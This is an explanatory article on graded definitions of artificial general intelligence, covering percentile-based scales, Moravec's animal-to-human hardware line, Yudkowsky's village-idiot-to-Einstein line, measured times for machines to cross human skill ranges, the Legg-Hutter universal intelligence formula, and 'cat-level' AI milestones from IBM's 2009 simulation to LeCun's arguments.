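# Graded definitions of artificial general intelligence and their human and animal reference points

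## What a graded definition of general intelligence consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, can do only the job its makers built it for. People disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. A threshold definition sets a single standard that a system either meets or doesn't, while a graded definition has several ordered levels, or a score, ranging from no AI to systems that outperform every human. Most graded definitions name their levels after a creature or a group of people, such as a cat, an unskilled person, the median skilled adult or the smartest human.

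One reason for having levels is that people don't agree on whether a given system is AGI, and a scale lets them judge how far along it is instead. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them answered that AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it could never be built. The sample is small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the answers varied this widely even though Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. There was the same disagreement over OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a month earlier.

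### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over from a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. He focused on whether machines could replace people because a machine that could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle would change the balance of power whether or not it was conscious. He also expected AI systems to be only roughly like people and to bypass human equivalence through varied and unexpected forms, which is a difficulty for any scale that defines its levels by comparison with people.

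The AI researcher Shane Legg came up with the same phrase independently. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written by Legg and others at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel did not love the word "general". He objected that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, although some systems are more general than others, which is already an argument for defining general intelligence by degrees.

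### Two definitions with a single bar

The best-known threshold definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting another project that shares its concern for safety if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying this trigger requires knowing what counts as success, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, that the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman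 published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

Surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and have set two different thresholds for it. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They chose this wording to avoid the phrase "human-level", which they expected respondents to resist, but one expert still wrote back that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also came to think that they should have specified "most", since most professions are not the same as the professions that most working people do. The 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI.

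Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term HLMI but made its definition more demanding. Their first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined it as the point when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They kept that wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), where the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the date is 2042 in the newest round, which uses answers from December 2024.

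The researchers also estimated when every occupation would become automatable, and their answer was 2098, 56 years after their date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap is surprising because such machines would seem able to do every job as well. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is so large, though they suspect that the definitions and the framing contribute. Only 10% of the researchers they invited responded, so the dates deserve caution, but a low response rate would not by itself explain a 56-year gap between two questions in the same survey. The two meanings of HLMI are also easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues, in a text mostly drafted by language models, attach the "typical human" wording to dates that Grace's respondents gave for "every task".

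Some definitions leave out human performance. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists proposals that set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. These thresholds are easier to check, but a company can make a lot of money from a system that is good at only a few things.

### The five parts of a scale

A definition with several levels needs more parts than one with a single threshold. A graded definition has five, even if some are not written down: a reference group, a set of tasks, a way to score them, a rule for combining the scores, and a grader.

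The reference group consists of the people or animals whose performance gives a level its meaning. For example, well over 99% of the world's adults know no Hungarian, so a program that can translate only a few hundred Hungarian words outperforms more than 99% of adults but is still worse than any professional Hungarian translator. DeepMind's levels of November 2023 compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in their March 2026 paper. Switching between these two groups could move a system up or down several levels even if its abilities stayed the same.

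The task set determines which performances count. OpenAI's charter covers economically valuable work, which excludes tasks that nobody pays for. Burnell and colleagues start from psychology and list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once. They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They want test items that no system has seen in training, because a remembered answer is poor evidence of general ability. They report that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can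 yet assess a system properly on all ten faculties.

The scoring method turns performance into a number. Under the DeepMind proposal, a large sample of people does the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and the system's score is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Tools complicate this comparison because a model today usually runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the model and harness together, as users encounter them. They concede that this has a drawback, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent.

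A combining rule turns results on many tasks into one level. The word "most" in the charter and in Müller and Bostrom's question is a vague combining rule.

The last component is the grader, the person or body that applies the definition to an actual system. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify one. A company that grades its own model has an interest in the result. Burnell and colleagues ask for an independent third party to audit the tasks and the results.

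### Percentiles, order and distance

A percentile is the share of the reference group that a system outperforms on a task. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the group. Percentiles are useful because they give a common unit to tasks scored in different ways. Seconds on a puzzle and marks on an essay can both be converted to a rank among people.

Percentiles rank people but don't show how far apart their scores are. IQ scores, for example, are constructed to follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The 50th percentile is a score of 100, the 90th is about 119, the 99th about 135 and the 99.9th about 146. Going from the 50th to the 90th percentile takes about 19 points, and going from the 90th to the 99th takes about 16, although the first step spans 40 percentile points and the second only 9.

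The measure cannot distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone in the sample, however far apart they are. The sample maximum also depends on who was sampled, and its uncertainty is hard to quantify, so Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest mark instead.

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, while an interval scale also has steps of equal size. If level 3 is above level 2 on an ordinal scale, we cannot infer that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2, or that a system that took a year over the first step will take a year over the next.

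The levels of driving automation, on which several AGI scales are modeled, are ordinal in this sense. SAE International, an engineers' association, first published them in 2014. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over within its conditions, and a level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The numbers are evenly spaced, but only the step from 2 to 3 moves the job of watching the road from the person to the machine.

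The levels of driving automation are popular because they gave engineers, regulators and journalists a shared vocabulary, and DeepMind researchers hoped in 2023 that their levels would do the same for AGI. But the driving levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, and a manufacturer assigns them according to what it designed the car to do. They don't rank the car by percentile against a reference group, so a level 4 car may drive worse than the median motorist. An AGI scale that ranks systems against people has to measure how well both perform, which the driving levels don't require.

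### One system at three levels

The combining rule can change which level a system receives. In an invented example, a system attempts ten tasks, beating 95% of people on six of them and 10% on the other four. Level 1 is below the 50th percentile, level 2 starts at the 50th, level 3 at the 90th and level 4 at the 99th.

| Combining rule | Working | Percentile | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (6 × 95 + 4 × 10) ÷ 10 | 61 | 2 |
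| Minimum | The weakest task decides | 10 | 1 |
| Most tasks | Six of the ten tasks are at 95 | 95 | 3 |

Depending on the rule, the same ten results make the system slightly better than the median person, much worse than the median person, or better than nine people in ten. All three ratings are correct, but each rule suits a different purpose. An employer who can give the four weak tasks to somebody else may reasonably use "most tasks". Someone who wants to leave the system alone with a whole job should use the minimum, because the job will eventually require something the system does badly. An average is useful for tracking progress over time, but it lets a very high score on one task offset a very low score on another.

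Averaging also assumes that equal gaps between percentiles represent equal gaps in performance, which they may not. Converting each percentile into a position on a bell curve, averaging the positions and converting back gives 68 instead of 61. The minimum and "most tasks" rules use only the order of the scores.

The word "most" is ambiguous. If it means more than half, the system is at level 3; if it means at least eight tasks in ten, the system is at level 1. The choice of tasks can also change the level, even if the system stays the same. If the examiner splits each of the four weak tasks into two, there are six strong results and eight weak ones. The average falls to 46, the strong tasks are no longer a majority, and all three rules place the system at level 1.

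Grading a machine by its minimum result across tasks is stricter than it sounds. If people's results on ten tasks were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would score at least the median on all ten. In fact, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even with bell-curve scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of tasks, only one in eleven would clear that bar. A machine that clears it is consistent across tasks in a way that few people are.

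Burnell and colleagues report a profile, with one position for each of the ten faculties, and give no overall level. This keeps information that a single number would lose. It also avoids assuming that intelligence can be compared as more or less along one dimension, which Müller and Bostrom had already doubted. However, there may be no way to rank two systems with different strengths. When they describe an impressive profile, they also use a rule that depends on the lowest of the ten positions: above the median on all ten faculties, or at the 99th percentile on all ten.

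## Ranking machines on one line from animals to geniuses, 1988 to 2014

Before anyone proposed percentiles for AGI, researchers often described machines' progress by comparing them with animals. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match a human brain. His method, which he revised in the 1990s, also placed flies, mice and monkeys on the same scale.

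### Moravec's hardware line

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. An efficient program needs around 100 instructions for each detection. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) multiplies these figures and then scales the result up by volume:

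- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina = 100 million MIPS.

The multiplier of 100,000 is generous. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. The brain is 1,500 cubic centimetres, which makes the ratio at least 30,000. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, he calculated the ratio by weight and got 75,000. Scaling by neurons instead of size makes a much larger difference. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. That would put the brain at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the estimate based on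 the 100,000 multiplier.

In the 1970s Moravec counted switching operations and estimated the brain's computing power at about 1 million MIPS. In 1988 he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 million. For the later estimate he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). His estimate therefore rose a hundredfold in about 25 years. He believed that computers were doubling in power every year, so this increase would delay his forecasts by less than seven years.

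The table combines animal comparisons from the 1998 paper with those in Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), which uses them to describe four future generations of robots.

| Computing power (MIPS) | Animal | Machine that Moravec put beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Housefly | Navlab, a self-driving vehicle of the 1990s |
| 1,000 | Guppy | Research robots of 2000 that mapped a room in three dimensions |
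| 5,000 | Lizard | A robot that can do simple chores but can't adapt, perhaps by 2010 |
| 100,000 | Mouse | A robot that learns from success and failure |
| 5 million | Monkey | A robot that rehearses its actions in a simulation |
| 100 million | Human | A robot that can abstract and generalize |

These figures are rough. The same article puts a rat's brain at 50,000 MIPS, based on a weight of one gram, which ranks the rat below the mouse. Moravec called the step from the retina to the whole brain "a risky extrapolation".

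The step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the visual system does. In another essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec says that most of the brain is still mysterious but that its neurons seem to do about as much work as the ones we understand. If the brain tissue used to plan a journey does more computing per gram than the tissue used to spot an edge, the human figure is too low. Scaling by volume would also rank elephants above humans, because an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a person's.

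The line also measures only hardware. Moravec rated each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, assuming someone had written the program. He expected the programs to follow, since AI had tended to improve as fast as researchers got better machines. His prediction that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 was about right. By 2025, a graphics card with a list price of around $2,000 could do roughly 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. But the card can't do anything a person does without a trained model, and how well it performs depends on that model.

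Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate. IBM's computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue matched a 3-million-MIPS machine. This is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a human brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. However, the match is weak evidence for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction. His 1988 figure for the brain would have implied that Kasparov used about a third of his brainpower, which also seems possible.

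Deep Blue is also hard to place on the line. It ranks just below a monkey if its chess chips are counted, and its general-purpose processors alone, at 1,000 MIPS, rank with a guppy, yet it beat the best human chess player in the world. Moravec recognized this unevenness. In the same paper, he imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction on the peaks, and computers as a flood rising over it. This picture seems better than the line because it can show a machine as far above us at one thing and far below us at another.

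### From the village idiot to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew the line that became famous in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). It has no numbers. He writes that in everyday life we think of intelligence as running from the "village idiot" to Einstein, since other people are the only minds we deal with socially. His own line starts with a mouse, followed by a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost on top of each other, with a long empty stretch to their right.

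Yudkowsky justifies the spacing by brain design. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor. A chimpanzee's brain differs from both by far more. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He meant how much two brains differ in construction, but Hofstadter may well have meant how much they differ in what they can achieve.

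According to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) cites Yudkowsky's warning that AI might seem to make a sharp jump in intelligence simply because people see the village idiot and Einstein as opposite extremes. In a 2015 talk, which Haas (2015) quotes in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom said AI might reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, a chimpanzee after many more, and a village idiot after still more. Then, "a few moments later", it would be beyond the physicist Ed Witten.

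One claim is that nothing will stop machines at the human level. *Plenty of room above us*, a 2011 restatement, argues this from the facts that neurons fire slowly and that a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, so human intelligence reflects the limits of our biology and is not an upper limit on intelligence in general. A second claim is that machines will get from the bottom of the human range to the top quickly. This needs separate support, because a machine could take fifty years to cross the range and then keep improving.

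The second claim is true only if mice, chimpanzees, people and machines can all be placed on one dimension, and distances on it reflect how much work it takes to get from one point to the next. Progress must also be roughly steady, or at least not slow down within the human range.

Comparative psychologists dispute the first premise even for animals, because species are good at different things. Deep Blue is a counterexample among machines. It beat Kasparov at chess but could not get around cluttered places as well as a mouse does, which is the ability Bostrom uses as his example of mouse-level AI.

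The second premise fails if we can choose the distances freely. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) presents a scale, which it labels as made up, on which a rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, the village idiot 60, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, a machine that improves at a constant rate takes almost three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from the rat to the village idiot. With Yudkowsky's spacing, the same step takes hardly any time. The creatures are the same on both scales, so the difference between the forecasts comes entirely from the spacing.

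Moravec's numbers at least give a calculated spacing between animals and humans. If computing power doubles every year, a machine would take 5.6 years to go from his mouse to his monkey and another 4.3 years to reach his human. Almost all healthy adults have brain volumes within a factor of two of each other, so the machine would cross that range in less than a year. Moravec's figures can give Bostrom's picture little more support than this, and even this assumes that a machine's performance tracks its hardware.

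In chess, machines needed enormously more computing to cover the range of skill among people whose brains are nearly the same size. Moravec reports that programs went from a rating of 800 in 1956, which he labels "infant", to over 2700, the level of a world champion, in 1997. Over that period, the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on Scott Alexander's blog, offers harmful mutations as one explanation for why such similar brains perform so differently. New mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people vary a lot in how well their brains work, even if improving on the best brains is very hard. Similarly, breaking one part of a car can halve its speed without changing its design. If this is right, Einstein and the village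 idiot could have almost the same design, as Yudkowsky argues, but we could infer little from that about how long engineers will need to get from one level of performance to the other.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

In 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected cases in which machines had improved from the level of poor human performers to that of the best, or close to it.

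| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft (a computer strategy game) | Beginner, 1998 | Superhuman, 2018 | About 21 years |
| ImageNet (naming what is in a photograph) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Chess is the clearest case because the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about three-quarters of the available score, whether they are novices or masters, so a given gap means the same thing anywhere on the scale. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. Programs reached beginner level almost as soon as they could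 play, then took about 49 years to surpass the best humans, or 41 years by Moravec's dates of 1956 and 1997. Either way, they spent almost no time below the human range and decades within it, the reverse of Bostrom's proportions.

Go programs took at most 19 years to reach beginner level and more than 30 to get from there to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo was a big leap, but *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* notes that earlier programs had improved fairly gradually. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and thought the data supported it, but he changed his mind about the data after reading Katja Grace, who had looked at longer histories.

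The end of the StarCraft range is less certain. Korzekwa (2020) labels it "superhuman" in his table, while the summary on AI Impacts' website (2020) describes it as "high professional". Machines crossed the ImageNet range quickly, but that range runs only from an untrained person to a trained one, with no equivalent of a world champion who has practised since childhood.

The human range in chess is narrower, but still not short, if it starts at an ordinary player who has practised instead of a beginner. A defender of the short stretch could call this the fairer starting point, because a beginner isn't a village idiot and most beginners would improve a great deal with practice. Moravec describes the rise in programs' chess ratings as steady, and going from 800 to 2700 in 41 years works out at about 46 points a year. At that pace a program needs around 24 years to go from 1600, the rating of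 a typical club player, to 2700. Draughts programs also took decades to reach the top. By Moravec's account, IBM had a program in 1958 that could beat a champion of Connecticut, but no program consistently beat the world champion until 1994.

An even fairer objection is that these examples are all games, and there are few of them. Dates are missing for many other tasks, partly because researchers sometimes test their programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found. Those tests show when a machine beat the best people but not when it passed ordinary ones. A general system might also cross the human range quickly even though chess programs took a long time, especially if it starts to speed up AI research. That speed-up is a separate argument for a fast crossing, and it would apply equally well if the human range were long.

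Another reason Bostrom expected acceleration was that a human-level AI that could read very fast would learn a great deal from the internet. In *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of his book, a reader asked why such a system wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. This was a good question, because developers do train language models on much of the public web, and did so well before anyone claimed the models were at human level.

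Since 2023, models have overtaken people much faster on some tests, although the measurements are harder to compare. ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. According to Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence*, GPT-4 and the other models tested in 2023 scored 60% in most categories, while people scored at least 91% in all of them. In 2025 the best models scored above 77% and people scored 73%. Models therefore overtook people in about two years, but the human score also fell by at least 18 points. People presumably hadn't become worse at the puzzles, so differences in who took the test or how researchers scored it must explain part of the reversal. Both studies compare models with people's average score, so they don't show how long a model takes to get from the level of the average person to that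 of the best.

Yudkowsky's line can be applied to language models, but the result depends on where we place them, and the line includes no method for doing that. Suppose that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, was at the level of a chimpanzee and GPT-4, from March 2023, at that of the village idiot. That gap took four years to cross, and the gap from the village idiot to Einstein should be far smaller, so an AI at Einstein's level should have arrived well before 2027. Some people would say that it has, with GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-2 is hard to place at any one point on the line, because it could write a paragraph of English but couldn't handle objects as a chimpanzee can.

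Yudkowsky's conclusion no longer depends on steady progress. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the companion website to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, forecasts progress that is "choppy and hard to predict". For example, poor long-term memory may be holding AI systems back, and they may improve suddenly once somebody fixes it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his argument that a change can transform society within a year and later turn out to have been gradual on the right metric. Both ideas are plausible, but they make the line less useful as a forecast, because we would learn the right metric only afterwards.

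The evidence that machines won't stop at the human level is much better. Chess programs kept improving for at least 11 years after they passed the best players, and Go programs for at least three.

### A measure with no creature in it

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid these problems by leaving animals and people out. In *Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

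Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, a program or anything else that takes actions and receives observations and rewards.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with a new observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
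- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its results.

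The weights heavily favour simple environments. In an invented example, three environments have complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits, which give them weights of 1/4, 1/32 and 1/1,024. Agent A collects 0.9 of the possible reward in the simplest, 0.1 in the next and nothing in the last, and scores 0.228. Agent B collects 0.6 in the simplest and all of the reward in the other two, but scores only 0.182, even though it would probably be the better choice for complicated work. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, so an agent that follows this principle when it learns will tend to score well.

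Of the five parts of a scale, this one lacks a reference group. Its task set is every environment in E, its score is expected reward, and its combining rule is a weighted sum. It also has no top level named after the best human, so two machines that both outperform every human can still get different scores.

Nobody can compute the score exactly. To find K(μ), we would have to find a program that simulates the environment and show that no shorter program does. We could run all the shorter programs, but some might run for a very long time without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. So when we find a short program that simulates the environment, we know that K(μ) is at most its length, but we can't in general know that it is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and an agent may go on collecting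 reward forever.

In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure with a test that generates random programs, uses them as environments and averages an agent's results. They used it to compare several simple learning algorithms. Such a test still depends on the programming language, because an environment that takes a few bits to describe in one language may take thousands in another. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a perverse enough choice of language, an agent that should get the highest score can get one of the lowest. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Legg later returned to comparing machines with people, as one of the researchers behind DeepMind's 2023 levels.

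## Cat-level intelligence as a milestone, 2009 to 2026

After Moravec's mice and monkeys, the cat became a popular milestone for AI, and "cat-level" can refer to either size or ability. In 2009, IBM researchers announced a computer simulation with more neurons than a cat's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, but the simulation could do nothing that a cat does. Since 2023, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that AI must match cats in ability before it can match people.

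### Simulating a cortex the size of a cat's

*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulator called C2, which ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they are strong enough. It then signals other neurons through synapses, connections that can grow stronger or weaker. Much of the wiring follows statistics from an anatomical study of cats, so it doesn't copy any particular cat's brain.

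The largest run had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, according to Modha (2009), who managed the project. TechNewsWorld reported at the time that a real cat's cortex has about 760 million neurons and 6 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain, so one second of brain activity took about 2 to 17 minutes to simulate. It was the latest in a series of simulations, each of which the team compared to an animal's brain or a fraction of one.

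| Date | Scale | Neurons | Synapses | Memory (terabytes) | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 40% of a mouse | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 | 19 |
| April 2007 | Rat | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 | 17 |
| March 2009 | 1% of a human | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 | 16 |
| November 2009 | Cat | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 | 17 |

Memory per synapse, shown in the last column, barely changes. The team moved up from rat to cat mainly by getting a computer with more memory. Modha told TechNewsWorld that the cat-sized run was the best they could manage with the machines available.

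The choice of animal for comparison also depends on whether we count neurons or synapses. TechNewsWorld puts a monkey's cortex at about 2 billion neurons and 20 trillion synapses, so the simulation had 81% of a monkey's neurons but 43% of its synapses.

The simulation resembled a brain in some ways. When the team stimulated it, activity spread between groups of neurons in a pattern similar to one neuroscientists have measured in animals. At other times the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as a sleeping brain does. But Modha warned that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire a system that thinks.

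Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran a competing project called Blue Brain, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer five days after the announcement and sent copies to reporters. He called the work a scam and "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. He objected on scientific grounds that IBM had used "point neurons", which have no branches and no detailed ion channels, the molecular gates that control a real neuron's electrical signals. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes Modha conceding, before the announcement, that the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. He and Markram therefore disagreed less than the letter suggests. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) points out that Modha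 insisted on the term "cat-scale" and kept correcting journalists who wrote that he had built a cat brain.

Markram's own simulated neurons were far more detailed, with hundreds of electrical compartments each. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung doubted that this was enough. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from his book, he objects that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success either, since anyone can run a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. His example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Biologists have mapped the connections between them, but when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating the worm's whole nervous system. Researchers still didn't know how the individual neurons behave. Computing power wasn't the obstacle, since a laptop can handle 300 neurons.

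Even the number of neurons in a cat's brain is uncertain. For *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017), Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues dissolved brain tissue in detergent and counted the cell nuclei. They found 250 million neurons in the cortex of the one cat they studied, a third of the 2009 figure. A brown bear's cortex weighed nine times as much as the cat's but had the same number of neurons, while a raccoon's weighed the same as the cat's and had 438 million. A simulation of the bear's cortex would therefore be nine times as large as one of the cat's if scaled by weight, but no larger if scaled by number of neurons.

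### LeCun's cats and dogs

On 5 February 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that the field would have to reach "Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before human-level AI, and that it was nowhere near either. He added that a house cat has far more common sense than any large language model (LLM).

A year later, LeCun supported this by comparing the size of language models with that of a cat's brain, in remarks quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024). A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, or 1.6 trillion synapses. LeCun treated a synapse as the equivalent of a parameter, one of the adjustable numbers in a model. According to unconfirmed reports, OpenAI's GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun argued that if language models were already as big as a cat's brain and still less capable,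 they must be missing something other than size.

These figures can't support strong conclusions. GPT-4 has about 0.3 times as many parameters as a cat has synapses, using the 2009 figure of 6 trillion synapses, but 3.5 times as many using 250 million cortical neurons and LeCun's 2,000 synapses for each. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the Language Log post, notes that a synapse and the cells it joins are much more complicated than a parameter, which would make the models smaller relative to a cat's brain. His readers pointed out that much of a cat's brain is used for seeing, walking and keeping the heart beating, which would make the models relatively larger. LeCun's conclusion doesn't really depend on the calculation, though, because if cats can do things that language models can't, that is true whatever the two sizes are.

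The abilities he credits to cats are a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning, as listed in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. A cat about to jump onto a shelf, for example, has to judge the distance and whether there is room to land. LeCun thinks that language models lack such a model of the world because they learn from text, and that text contains too little of what an animal learns by looking. In talks in 2024 he compared what a four-year-old has seen with what a language model has read:

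- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves = about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes.
- Language model: 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes.

The multiplication is correct. It gives the child 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounded to 50, and the 16,000 hours work out to a realistic 11 hours a day. The figure of 20 million bytes a second is doubtful. In later versions of the talk, LeCun used about 2 million and put the training text at about 10^14 bytes, which made the amounts of data for the child and the model roughly equal.

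Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since what we see changes little from one moment to the next. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still learn to talk, reason and find their way around. A kitten learns to hunt within months, after far fewer waking hours than a four-year-old has had. Cats' abilities must come from something besides the volume of data, such as what evolution has built into their brains or the chance to act on the world and see what happens.

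### Can a system that writes software be below a cat?

Programs built on language models can now prove theorems and write working software, which no cat can do, so it seems odd to rank them below cats. Liberman made a milder version of this point in 2024, when he added to his post that "smart" can mean many things and that cats can't summarize the news.

LeCun replies that success at this kind of task tells us little about the abilities he has in mind. Business Insider reported that at a conference in Paris in 2023, he said AI could pass the bar exam for American lawyers but couldn't load a dishwasher, which a 10-year-old could learn in ten minutes. He concluded that something big was missing "to reach not just human level intelligence, but even dog intelligence". In the same remarks, also covered by TheWrap, he said that most human knowledge has nothing to do with language.

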